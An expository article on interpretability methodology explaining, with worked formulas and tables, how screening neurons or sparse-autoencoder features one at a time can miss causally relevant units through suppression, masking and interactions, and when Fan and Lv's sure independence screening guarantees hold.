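# Why screening neurons or sparse features one at a time misses causally relevant units

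## What it means to screen units one at a time

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A large language model has too many parts to examine by hand, so researchers usually score every part for how closely its activity follows the behaviour they care about, then study only the top scorers. Statisticians call this independence screening, because it scores each variable without regard to the others. Researchers in many fields used it for years with little theory behind it, until *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2008) gave conditions under which it keeps every variable that matters. When those conditions fail, screening can discard parts of the network that help to produce the behaviour.

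Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) give a typical case in *CorrSteer*. They wanted to find the features that help Gemma-2 2B, a small open language model from Google, answer exam questions correctly. They had a record of whether the model correctly answered each of about 4,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They computed the correlation between each feature's activity and the correctness of the answer for about 16,000 candidate features at each of the model's 26 layers, more than 400,000 in all. In one version of the method, they then kept only the best feature per layer. They waited until after this selection to test whether artificially strengthening the chosen features improved the answers.

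### Units and labels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token. Each layer includes a small network whose intermediate values are the outputs of its neurons, and a neuron's activation is its value on a given token. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain why neurons are hard to interpret. A model can represent more properties than it has dimensions by spreading each property over several neurons, which is called superposition, so one neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers still look for the neurons behind particular behaviours, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) sets out five checks on attempts to trace hallucination to a small set of neurons.

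A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's vector $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and then to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Training penalises both the error in $\hat h$ and the amount of activity in $z$, so the SAE learns to describe each $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a sparse feature (many papers say "latent"). Its activation is its entry in $z$, and its direction is the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) ranks features from dictionaries of 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000, while *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*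 (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 131,000 features at a single layer. Screening treats both neurons and sparse features as variables with an activation on each input, and the word *unit* covers both.

A prompt has many tokens, so a researcher must first reduce each unit's activations to one number per prompt. Some researchers use only the activation at the last token. Cho and colleagues take the maximum over the tokens the model generates. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses both the maximum over a stretch of text and the share of its tokens on which the feature fires. The choice can change how the units rank, since a feature that fires strongly but only once ranks high by the maximum and low by the share.

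Screening also requires a label. An *input label* records a property of the text, such as its language or the tense of a verb. Gurnee and colleagues used more than a hundred of these. An *output label* records what the model did, such as whether it refused or answered correctly. A high score against an input label doesn't show that the model uses the unit, because a unit may track the language of a text perfectly even if nothing later in the model uses that signal. An output label at least records something the units could have helped cause.

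Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, labeled each basketball player, film, city or song "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if the model got every fact wrong. Although the label is attached to a name in the text, it is an output label because it records the model's own performance.

### The scores in use

Suppose there are $n$ prompts, of which $n_1$ show the behaviour ($y=1$) and $n_0$ do not ($y=0$). For unit $j$, write $\bar z_{1j}$ and $\bar z_{0j}$ for its mean activation in the two groups, and $s_{1j}$ and $s_{0j}$ for its standard deviations. A *marginal score* is any measure of association between this one unit and the label that ignores all the other units. Cho and colleagues use the Pearson correlation:

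$$r_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_j, y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j)\operatorname{Var}(y)}}$$

The two-sample t-statistic divides the gap between the group means by its standard error. Ferrando and colleagues used it to look for features that separate a chat model's correct answers from its wrong ones:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar z_{1j} - \bar z_{0j}}{\sqrt{s_{1j}^2/n_1 + s_{0j}^2/n_0}}$$

These two look different, but for a balanced label they give the same ranking. Fan and Lv show this by standardising every variable and coding the label as $+1$ and $-1$. The correlation score then becomes the sum of a variable's values in one class minus the sum in the other, which with equal classes is a rescaled t-statistic. In the notation above, the exact relation when $n_1 = n_0$ is

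$$|r_j| = \frac{|t_j|}{\sqrt{t_j^2 + n - 2}}$$

The right-hand side rises whenever $|t_j|$ rises, and $n$ is the same for every unit, so the order of the units cannot change.

Many behaviours are rare, however, which makes the classes very unequal in size. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, note that correlation and the t-statistic still match in this case if the label has a suitable numerical coding and the t-statistic uses one pooled variance for both classes. The formula above keeps the variances separate, which can matter a lot for sparse features. Suppose there are 100 refusals among 4,000 prompts, and two units whose means both differ by 1 between the groups. The first is nearly silent outside refusals, with a standard deviation of 2 on refusals and 0.1 elsewhere. The second has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.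 Correlation ranks the first unit well above the second, at 0.43 against 0.15. The t-statistic reverses the order, at 5.0 against 9.9, because the first unit's high variability in the small class raises its standard error.

A simpler score is the unnormalized *difference in mean activation*, $\bar z_{1j} - \bar z_{0j}$. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) ranks features by its absolute value, and *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) applies the same idea to neurons. This score depends on each unit's scale. Suppose one unit averages 12 on refusals and 10 on other prompts, with a standard deviation of 20, and a second averages 0.6 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first unit has the larger difference in means, 2 compared with 0.5. But with 2,000 prompts in each group, its t-statistic is about 3, while the second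 unit's is about 32.

The raw difference is still a valid measure. The SAE rebuilds $h$ by adding up activations times directions, so if the directions all have the same length, the raw difference measures how much each feature contributes to the gap between the two groups' average reconstructions. The t-statistic instead measures the difference relative to the feature's variability. Standardising across the dictionary, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* does, shifts and rescales all the differences in a contrast together, so they still reflect these contributions and are not adjusted for how variable each feature is.

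The *difference in activation frequency* is $f_{1j} - f_{0j}$, where $f_{1j}$ and $f_{0j}$ are the shares of prompts in each group on which the unit's activation is above zero. It ignores how strong the activation is. Ferrando and colleagues used it to find features for known and unknown entities. They first removed features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. They then took each remaining feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature with the highest minimum, which ruled out features specific to one type, such as films.

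Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a frequency score with a t-statistic. They labelled a model's solutions to 1,000 Python problems by whether the code passed its tests, and used half of the problems to choose features. For correct code, the two scores gave different features in layer 16 of the model, and for incorrect code they gave features in different layers. One likely reason is that the t-statistic uses the mean and standard deviation of only the non-zero activations. A feature that fires ten times as often on correct code as on incorrect code, but with the same strength when it fires, gets a high frequency score and a t-statistic near zero.

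*Mutual information* is the most general of the scores in common use:

$$I(z_j; y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)P(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero only if the unit's activation and the label are statistically independent. It can therefore detect a unit that is moderately active during refusals and either silent or very active otherwise, even if the two group means are equal and the correlation is zero. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto et al., 2024) used it to find features that control whether a model answers from a supplied passage or from memory when the two conflict.

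Mutual information is still a marginal score, because its formula includes only the distribution of one unit and the label. For example, a model might have two independent units, each active on half of the prompts, and refuse only when exactly one of them is active. Each unit alone has zero mutual information with refusal, but the two together determine it. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a combination of features drives the choice between passage and memory, yet they score the features one at a time. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods treat features as independent units and ignore their interactions.

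Other scores also rate one unit at a time. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits a separate logistic regression to each feature. The choice of marginal score affects which units rank highest, sometimes a lot, but no marginal score accounts for the rest of the network.

### Why the method is popular

Screening takes little computation. Fan and Lv put it on the order of $np$ operations, where $n$ is the number of samples and $p$ is the number of variables. In the MMLU case, that is about 1.7 billion multiplications and additions, on top of running the model once on each of the 4,000 questions. Intervening on every feature separately for every question would require running the model about 1.7 billion times. Correlation also has a practical advantage over mutual information because Cho and colleagues can update it as the data arrive, without storing the activations.

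The method also needs no model of how the units relate to one another. 400,000 features form about 80 billion pairs, and a few thousand prompts are too few to estimate all their correlations reliably. Ordinary regression can't fit every unit at once either, because the data do not determine the coefficients when there are more coefficients than samples. Searching for the best small set of units is also hard, because the number of possible sets grows very quickly with set size.

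For these reasons, screening is often the first step in methods that consider units together. Gurnee and colleagues' procedure finds the provably best small set of neurons for predicting a label, but they first filtered the neurons by difference in means to keep the computation manageable. Kantamneni and colleagues fit a joint classifier to the 16 or 128 SAE features with the largest mean differences. Both methods therefore consider only units that passed the screen.

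### Two ways to go wrong

Researchers usually want to know more about a high-scoring unit than its score measures, so it helps to distinguish association, joint weight and causal effect. *Association* is the tendency of a unit's activation and the label to vary together, whatever the reason. A *joint weight* is the unit's coefficient in a model that predicts the label from many units at once, so it reflects what the unit adds beyond the others. A *causal effect* is the change in the network's behaviour when someone intervenes on the unit by setting or shifting its activation. A unit is *causally relevant* to a behaviour if intervening on it, alone or together with other units, changes that behaviour.

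Screening measures association, and people use it to find causally relevant units. It can fail by keeping units that are irrelevant. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a stark example. It took the 100 features in one layer of a Gemma model that fired disproportionately often on reasoning text. Of these, 96 responded significantly to particular tokens, and closer analysis classed the other four as confounds too, leaving no genuine reasoning features. (That verdict concerns what the features respond to, rather than what happens when someone shifts them.)

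Screening can also miss relevant units. Fan and Lv describe two ways this can happen. A variable that contributes jointly with others may have no correlation with the outcome on its own. Or an important variable may be only weakly correlated with the outcome and fall below the cut-off, because unimportant variables that are correlated with important ones score higher. Genetics researchers have long used two-sample tests to pick out disease genes, and Fan and Lv warn in their survey that these tests "can miss important signature genes".

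Losing a relevant unit is harder to detect than keeping an irrelevant one. A later intervention can expose an irrelevant unit that survives the screen. Cho and colleagues' method, for example, discards features that correlate with success but fail to improve the answers when strengthened. A relevant unit that falls below the cut-off gets no such test. In the version that keeps one feature per layer, the other 16,000 or so at that layer never undergo an intervention, so the results would not reveal a causally relevant feature among them. The theory of screening addresses this loss of relevant units most directly.

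## How correlation between units distorts a unit's own score

Fan and Lv's two ways of losing an important variable both depend on correlation between variables, and one short formula accounts for both.

### The covariance formula

Suppose a researcher rescales every unit to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the prompts, and suppose the label is a weighted sum of the units plus noise:

$$Y = b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_pX_p + \varepsilon$$

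Here $b_k$ is the joint weight of unit $k$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with every unit. To find the covariance of unit $j$ with the label, substitute the sum for $Y$ and take the covariance term by term:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, Y) = \sum_{k} b_k \operatorname{Cov}(X_j, X_k) + \operatorname{Cov}(X_j, \varepsilon)$$

The last term is zero. Because every unit has variance 1, $\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, X_k)$ is simply the correlation $r_{jk}$, and a unit's correlation with itself is 1. Separating out the term for unit $j$ gives

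$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, Y) = b_j + \sum_{k \neq j} r_{jk}\, b_k$$

A unit's marginal score is therefore its own joint weight plus a contribution from every relevant unit correlated with it. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of $Y$ gives the Pearson correlation. The divisor is the same for all units, so the ranking doesn't change.

The formula also holds exactly for a yes-or-no label such as refusal, which is not a weighted sum of activations, if the $b_k$ are the weights of the linear prediction of the label with the smallest average squared error. This works because the error of that prediction is uncorrelated with every unit. The formula also applies to neurons recorded in a brain.

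In matrix form, the vector of covariances is the correlation matrix times the vector of joint weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation to convert the weights of a trained linear classifier into each input's covariance with the classifier's output. Screening measures only the covariances, and many combinations of correlations and weights produce the same covariances.

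Weak correlations can distort a unit's score if there are enough of them. Suppose a unit of weight 0.2 has a correlation of only 0.05 with each of 100 other units, also of weight 0.2. Together the others contribute 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 to its score, five times its own weight. A single weakly correlated unit can have a similar effect if its weight is large. *A note on marginal correlation based screening* (Dutta and Roy, 2017) gives an example with two relevant variables, of weights −0.8 and 12.8, whose correlation is 1/16. The heavier variable adds 12.8/16 = 0.8 to the lighter one's covariance with the outcome, which cancels the −0.8 from its own weight and leaves exactly zero.

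### Suppression

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model refuses some requests, and let $Y$ be a numerical refusal score. One unit responds to weapons and has a joint weight of 1. Another responds to history and has a joint weight of −0.8, because a historical setting makes refusal less likely. Most of the prompts that mention weapons are history questions, so the two units have a correlation of 0.8. There is no noise. The formula gives

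$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_{\text{weapons}}, Y) = 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.8) = 0.36$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_{\text{history}}, Y) = -0.8 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0$$

When the history unit is active, the weapons unit tends to be active too, and on average the rise in refusal from one exactly cancels the fall from the other. Screening units one at a time would therefore discard the history unit, even though its weight is nearly as large as the weapons unit's.

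The variance of $Y$ is $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The weapons unit's covariance with $Y$, the refusal score, is also 0.36, so their correlation is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 and the unit explains 36% of the score's variance. The history unit explains none of the variance alone, but the two units together explain all of it, since $Y$ is exactly $X_{\text{weapons}} - 0.8X_{\text{history}}$. The history unit helps in combination because subtracting $0.8X_{\text{history}}$ removes the part of the weapons unit's activation that is predictable from the history unit, and $Y$ is what remains.

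Changing the history unit's weight, with everything else fixed, produces the whole range of distortions:

| Joint weight of history unit | Its covariance with $Y$ | Its correlation with $Y$ | Weapons unit's correlation with $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.2 | −0.89 | −0.45 |
| −1.25 | −0.45 | −0.60 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
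| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

When the history unit's weight is −1, its covariance with refusal is a fifth of that weight. At −0.4, the covariance has the wrong sign. A screen that ranks by absolute value might keep the unit, but the researcher would then think it raises refusal when it lowers it. At −1.25, the weapons unit has a score of zero. At 0, the history unit has no effect on refusal but still has a correlation of 0.80 with it, which makes it a proxy unit.

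A screen can miss a unit even without exact cancellation, which requires the weight to match the correlation precisely. The screen discards every unit that scores below its cut-off, and a score can be well away from zero and still be too low. In this example, any weight between −0.9 and −0.7 leaves the history unit with a correlation below 0.17 in absolute value.

Near-cancellation also occurs in real data. Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, describe a 2003 study by Walker of administrators' salaries at private educational institutions. Level of education had a correlation of only 0.014 with salary, but adding it to a regression raised the share of variance explained from 22% to 36%, and its coefficient was negative and statistically significant. At public institutions the gain was much smaller, from 26% to 28%. Pandey and Elliott warn that researchers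 often screen out such variables before fitting any joint model, because each one has little correlation with the outcome.

*Suppressor Effects* (Williams, 2015) illustrates sign reversal with Head Start, an American programme for children from disadvantaged backgrounds. In Williams's model, the programme raises achievement, while poverty lowers it and makes participation more likely. Participants can then do worse on average than other children even though the programme helps them.

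### Definitions of a suppressor variable

Statisticians knew about these effects long before anyone screened neural networks. Pandey and Elliott trace the idea to Mendershausen, who in 1939 wrote of "clearing variates", variables that have no connection to the outcome but help explain it through their connection to other predictors. Horst introduced the name "suppressor variable" in 1941. *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) lists Horst's three conditions for a suppressor: it has no correlation with the outcome, is correlated with another predictor, and increases the variance explained.

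Horst reasoned that most predictors contain a part related to the outcome and a part unrelated to it, and that a suppressor helps to remove the unrelated part. In a medical example from Wilming and colleagues, a physiological marker indicates a disease, but its baseline differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. Sex alone does not predict who is ill, but a model that is also given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline from the marker and diagnose more accurately.

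Over the next fifty years, the concept grew well beyond this case, as Tzelgov and Henik (1991) recount in *Suppression situations in psychological research*. In 1957 Lubin added negative suppressors, which correlate positively with the outcome but have a negative weight in the joint model, like the history unit at −0.4. In 1974 Conger dropped the requirement of zero correlation and defined a suppressor as any variable whose inclusion increases another variable's regression weight, whatever the suppressor's own weight or correlation. This definition covers pairs in which each variable increases the other's weight, which Conger called reciprocal suppression.

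Friedman and Wall organised these cases by fixing each predictor's correlation with the outcome and varying the correlation between the predictors. With two predictors whose marginal correlations are $c_1$ and $c_2$ and whose correlation with each other is $r$, the covariance formula can be solved for the joint weights (now on the scale of a standardised label):

$$b_1 = \frac{c_1 - r c_2}{1 - r^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{c_2 - r c_1}{1 - r^2}$$

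Allison (2022), in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, gives an example with $c_1 = 0.40$, $c_2 = 0.20$ and $r = 0.60$, where the weaker predictor has a positive correlation with the outcome but a joint weight of about −0.06. Keeping Allison's two marginal correlations and changing only $r$ gives one example from each of Friedman and Wall's four regions:

| $r$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Variance explained together | Region |
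|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 37% | enhancement |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 17% | redundancy |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 16% | suppression |
| 0.9 | 1.16 | −0.84 | 29% | enhancement |

Separately, the two predictors explain 16% and 4% of the variance, or 20% in total. In enhancement, they explain more than this total together. Redundancy is the case most analysts expect, in which the predictors overlap and each one's joint weight is smaller than its marginal correlation. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) sets out the boundaries between cases, which here fall at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 between the predictors. A screen would give the weaker predictor the same score in every row, although its joint weight ranges from 0.53 to −0.84.

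Nazifi and Fadishei also simulate an extreme case that Hamilton described in 1987. Two predictors correlate at just 0.07 and −0.03 with the outcome but at 0.994 with each other. Fitted together, they get weights of about 9.5 and −9.5 and explain 99.7% of the variance in the outcome. The outcome depends on the small difference between the two predictors, so a screen that scores each one alone could easily discard both.

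The definitions give different results even for the simple example of weapons and history. With a weight of −0.8, the history unit is a suppressor under both Horst's and Conger's definitions, and the pair shows enhancement. With a weight of −1, the history unit no longer meets Horst's condition, because its correlation with refusal is −0.32, but it still meets Conger's, and the pair shows enhancement. With a weight of −0.4, only Conger's definition applies. The pair shows no enhancement because the units' separate shares of variance add up to about 120%, and together they can't explain more than 100%. *Suppression situations in multiple linear regression* (Shieh, 2006) compares the two most common definitions and argues that earlier results for two predictors were incomplete and oversimplified.

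More recent work defines suppressors by causal structure instead of regression weights. *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* (Kim, 2019) looks for the causal arrangements behind suppression. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, say that the older definitions partly contradict one another. They define a suppressor as a variable connected to the outcome by a path containing a collider, which is a variable with two separate causes. In their example, both diabetes and a large breakfast raise a patient's blood glucose. Breakfast has no link to diabetes in general, but among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a lot are less likely to be diabetic, because the food already explains the reading. Glucose is the collider in this example, and breakfast is the suppressor. The history unit would not qualify as a suppressor if it affected refusal directly and its correlation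 with the weapons unit came from a shared cause, since no collider would then lie between it and refusal.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe suppressors as variables that "improve predictions without being predictive themselves", and they criticise explanation methods that assign them importance. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and a model may still need a patient's age to correct for the usual rise in blood pressure over time. On their view, a marginal score is right to give such a variable zero. That is reasonable for age, which has no effect on the disease. But the history unit also gets zero, even though it is assumed to affect refusal. Covariances alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so whether a suppressor counts as causally relevant depends on what happens when someone intervenes on it.

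### Masking

In masking, a relevant unit keeps an accurate score and still loses its place to units with no effect. Suppose one unit has a joint weight of 1. Fifty inert units each have a correlation of 0.6 with it. One further unit has a weight of 0.4 and is uncorrelated with all the others. With no noise, the scores are:

| Unit | Joint weight | Covariance with $Y$ | Correlation with $Y$ | Rank |
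|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong unit | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Fifty proxies | 0 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 2–51 |
| Independent unit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 52 |

A researcher who keeps the top 50 units gets the strong unit and 49 inert proxies but misses the only other causally relevant unit. A proxy's score is its correlation with the strong unit times the strong unit's weight, so any proxy with a correlation above 0.4 outranks an independent unit of weight 0.4. The independent unit's rank depends only on the number of such proxies.

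A masked unit is fairly easy to recover with a longer list. A list of 52 would include it, and so would a rule that keeps every unit with a statistically significant score, since a correlation of 0.37 over 4,000 prompts has a t-statistic of about 25. Both methods also keep all fifty proxies, which someone then has to test. A longer list helps much less with a suppressed unit whose true correlation is zero, because its rank among the other uncorrelated units is a matter of chance.

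Masking is most severe when the list is very short. The version of CorrSteer that keeps one feature per layer can exclude a relevant feature because one other is stronger, even without proxies.

Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, note that gene expression levels are often strongly correlated, and that earlier research found that screening genes by their correlation with the outcome missed some that were critical for classifying leukaemia. In their simulations, marginal correlation ranked variables less accurately than measures that account for the other variables, especially when some variables were suppressed or weak.

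### Why more data does not help

A larger sample corrects ranking mistakes due to random error, but not those due to suppression and masking, which are present in the true covariances. As the number of prompts grows, the history unit's estimated score approaches zero, and the independent unit's estimated rank settles at 52.

A masked unit can be more likely to pass the screen with a small sample than with a large one. With 100 prompts, the correlations of 0.56 and 0.37 each have a random error of roughly 0.07 to 0.09, so the independent unit sometimes gets into the top 50 by luck. With 4,000 prompts, the error is only about 0.01, and the unit almost never gets into the top 50.

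Dutta and Roy show both patterns in simulations with twice as many variables as samples. Their screen keeps as many variables as there are samples, so it drops half of them. In their zero-covariance example, it dropped the variable with weight −0.8 in 56% of runs with 50 samples and 62% of runs with 1,000, and less often at sample sizes in between. These rates are close to the 50% expected by chance, since the variable's score is pure noise.

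Their other example combines suppression and masking. Every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.1. Five variables are relevant, and Dutta and Roy choose the weights by solving a set of equations, which gives about −3.3 for four of them and 53.3 for the fifth. If all correlations equal $\rho$ and the weights add up to $B$, the covariance formula simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, Y) = (1-\rho)\,b_j + \rho B$$

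Here $B$ is 40, so every inert variable has a covariance of 4 with the outcome. The four variables with weight −3.3 have a covariance of −3 + 4 = 1. Correlation with the heavy variable reverses the sign of their scores, and every inert variable outranks them.

The screen dropped each of the four variables in 54% to 68% of runs with 100 samples, 83% to 92% with 500, and 96% to 97% with 1,000. Dutta and Roy also doubled the number of variables whenever they doubled the number of samples. But the screen kept half of the variables each time, so the extra inert variables are unlikely to explain the rise. A better explanation is that larger samples reproduced the true, misleading order more accurately. In a harder version with 100 samples and 10,000 variables, the screen kept only 1% of the variables and dropped each of the four in at least 97% of runs.

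### Interaction without correlation

Screening can also miss relevant units that are completely uncorrelated with one another. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $Y = X_1X_2$. Both units have mean zero, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1, Y) = E[X_1^2 X_2] = E[X_2] = 0$$

The same holds for $X_2$. If −1 means inactive and $Y = -1$ means refusal, this is the earlier example of refusal when exactly one of two units is active. Unlike in suppression, the joint weights are also zero, because no weighted sum of the two units predicts $Y$ better than a constant. A regression on both units would therefore also miss them unless it included their product.

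The result depends on the values the units take. Martin and Haufe use the product $Y$ of two independent variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, to argue that marginal scores are insufficient. They give the variables the values 0 and 1 and mistakenly state that each has zero importance alone. With these values, $Y$ is 1 only when both variables are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Knowing that $X_1$ is 1 raises the expected value of $Y$ from 1/4 to 1/2, and knowing that it is 0 lowers it to 0. Each variable has a correlation of about 0.58 with $Y$. Martin and Haufe's argument would hold with the values +1 and −1 instead.

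Because an SAE feature is inactive on most inputs, how easily a screen misses its effect depends on how it combines with other features. Suppose a model refuses when exactly one of two independent features is active, and that the partner of a given feature is active on a share $q$ of prompts. The refusal rate is $1-q$ when the given feature is active and $q$ when it is not, a difference of $1-2q$. This difference is zero if the partner is active on half of the prompts, but 0.96 if it is active on 2% of them, so a rarely active partner hides very little of the feature's effect. The effect is easier to miss if the model refuses only when both features are active, because the difference in refusal rates is then $q$, or 0.02 with the same partner.

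### When correlation is harmless or helpful

If no units are correlated, each unit's covariance equals its joint weight, so screening ranks the units correctly. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives a related result for classification. If the variables are uncorrelated within each class, ranking them by Fisher's criterion, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, is optimal for Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier.

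Two such variables may still be correlated over the whole dataset because both track the label. In one of Guyon and Elisseeff's examples, two variables each have a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent noise. Their overall correlation is 0.5, but neither is superfluous, because averaging them cancels some of the noise and separates the classes better by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If the two variables share nearly all their noise, their average is no better than either one alone, and a screen that drops one loses almost nothing for prediction. Introduction to Machine Learning's *Filter Methods Can Be Misleading*, a set of lecture slides based on their paper, shows a third version in which the noise in one variable tends to offset the noise in the other. Using both then separates the classes much better, although each variable looks the same on its own as in the other two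 versions.

Correlation with inert units doesn't change a relevant unit's own score, because a unit with zero weight adds nothing to the sum that determines the score. Fifty such inert proxies do no harm if the researcher's list has room for them and the researcher then tests every unit on it.

Correlation can also raise the scores of relevant units when their weights have the same sign. If two units each have a weight of 0.3 and their correlation is 0.7, each has a covariance of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 with the label, so both now outrank an inert unit with a covariance of 0.4.

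By the formula for equal correlations, if all the relevant weights are positive and $\rho$ is positive and below 1, each relevant unit scores higher than every inert unit by $(1-\rho)b_j$, so ranking by the true covariances puts the relevant units first. With three relevant units of weight 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between all units, relevant units have a covariance of 1.2 and inert ones 0.3. In a similar simulation with only 20 samples, Fan and Lv's screen kept all three relevant variables more often at a correlation of 0.1 than at zero. At 0.9 the covariances are 2.8 and 2.7. The order is still right, but random error can easily hide such a small gap, and a larger sample does help in this case.

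## When sure independence screening keeps every relevant variable

Fan and Lv proved that screening keeps every relevant variable if four conditions hold. One of these conditions comes close to assuming that suppression does not occur.

### The procedure and the guarantee

Fan and Lv rescale every variable to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, compute its sample covariance with the outcome, rank the variables by absolute covariance and keep the top $d$. For $n$ samples, they suggest $d = n-1$ or $d = n/\log n$ (natural log), so that a later joint regression has fewer weights to fit than samples, though the list can be longer. For the 4,000 MMLU questions in CorrSteer, the two cut-offs would be 3,999 and 482 features, whereas keeping one feature per layer gives 26.

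A screen has the *sure screening property* if the probability that all relevant variables survive tends to one as the sample grows. The property doesn't limit how many irrelevant variables survive, so a screen that keeps every variable has it trivially. It is useful only when the screen also keeps few variables.

The theorem uses two rates. The number $\kappa$ describes how quickly the smallest relevant weight may shrink as $n$ grows, and $\tau$ describes how quickly the overall correlation among the variables may grow. If four conditions hold and $2\kappa + \tau < 1$, then a list whose length grows suitably faster than $n^{2\kappa+\tau}$, but still more slowly than $n$, satisfies

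$$P(\text{all relevant variables survive}) = 1 - O\!\left(\exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,n^{1-2\kappa}}{\log n}\right)\right)$$

for some constant $C > 0$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, for example, the list must grow faster than $\sqrt n$. Weaker signals and stronger correlations both call for longer lists.

### The four conditions

Condition 1 requires the number of variables, $p$, to exceed $n$, and $\log p$ to grow no faster than $n^\xi$ for some $\xi$ below $1-2\kappa$. This limit is loose because the highest score that inert variables reach by chance rises very slowly with their number. With 4,000 samples, the largest chance correlation is about 0.06 among 4,000 unrelated variables and about 0.075 among 400,000.

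Condition 2 requires that the variables' joint distribution look the same from every direction after a linear transformation that makes them uncorrelated with variance 1. The transformed data must also be spread about evenly over the directions that the samples span, and the noise in the outcome must be normal. Normally distributed variables meet the condition. Fan and Lv conjecture that many other distributions with the same symmetry also meet the requirement of even spread.

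Condition 3 requires the outcome to have bounded variance and makes two demands on every relevant variable $j$:

$$|b_j| \ge \frac{c_2}{n^\kappa}, \qquad \frac{|\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, Y)|}{|b_j|} \ge c_3$$

where $c_2$ and $c_3$ are positive constants. The first demand is that no relevant weight is too small to detect. Since random error in a score is about $1/\sqrt n$, $\kappa$ has to be below 1/2. The second is that correlated variables never cancel more than a certain fraction of a variable's own contribution to its score. If the relevant variables are uncorrelated, the ratio is exactly 1. For the history unit with weight −1, which has a covariance of −0.2 with refusal, it is 0.2. With weight −0.8 it is zero, and the condition fails.

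The theorem's assumptions exclude severe cases of suppression, as Fan and Lv say, so it does not show that screening works under suppression. The assumptions do allow a reversed sign. The history unit has a weight of −0.4 and a covariance of +0.4, so the ratio of covariance to weight is 1 in absolute value.

The scores alone are not enough to check Condition 3, because they estimate only the covariance and the ratio also depends on the weight. A unit with a score near zero may be inert, so that the condition does not apply to it, or it may have a large weight whose effect on the score is cancelled by other units, so that the condition fails. Telling these apart takes a joint model of the units, which screening is supposed to make feasible. The condition also concerns a sequence of ever larger problems. In one fixed dataset, any non-zero ratio satisfies it for some $c_3$, so the size of the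 ratio is what matters in practice.

Condition 4 limits collinearity by requiring that $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the variables' correlation matrix, grow no faster than $n^\tau$. This eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the standardised variables can have when the squared weights add up to 1. It equals 1 if the variables are uncorrelated and $p$ if they are all copies of one another.

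A counting argument explains why collinearity governs the length of the list. In matrix form, the covariance formula implies

$$\sum_{j} \operatorname{Cov}(X_j, Y)^2 \le \lambda_{\max} \operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

The sum of the variables' squared covariances with the outcome is therefore limited, and at most $\lambda_{\max}/r^2$ variables can have a correlation of $r$ or more with it. If every relevant variable has a correlation of at least $r$, a list of that many top-ranked variables will include them all, apart from sampling error. Fan and Lv use a similar count in their proof, based on the sample scores.

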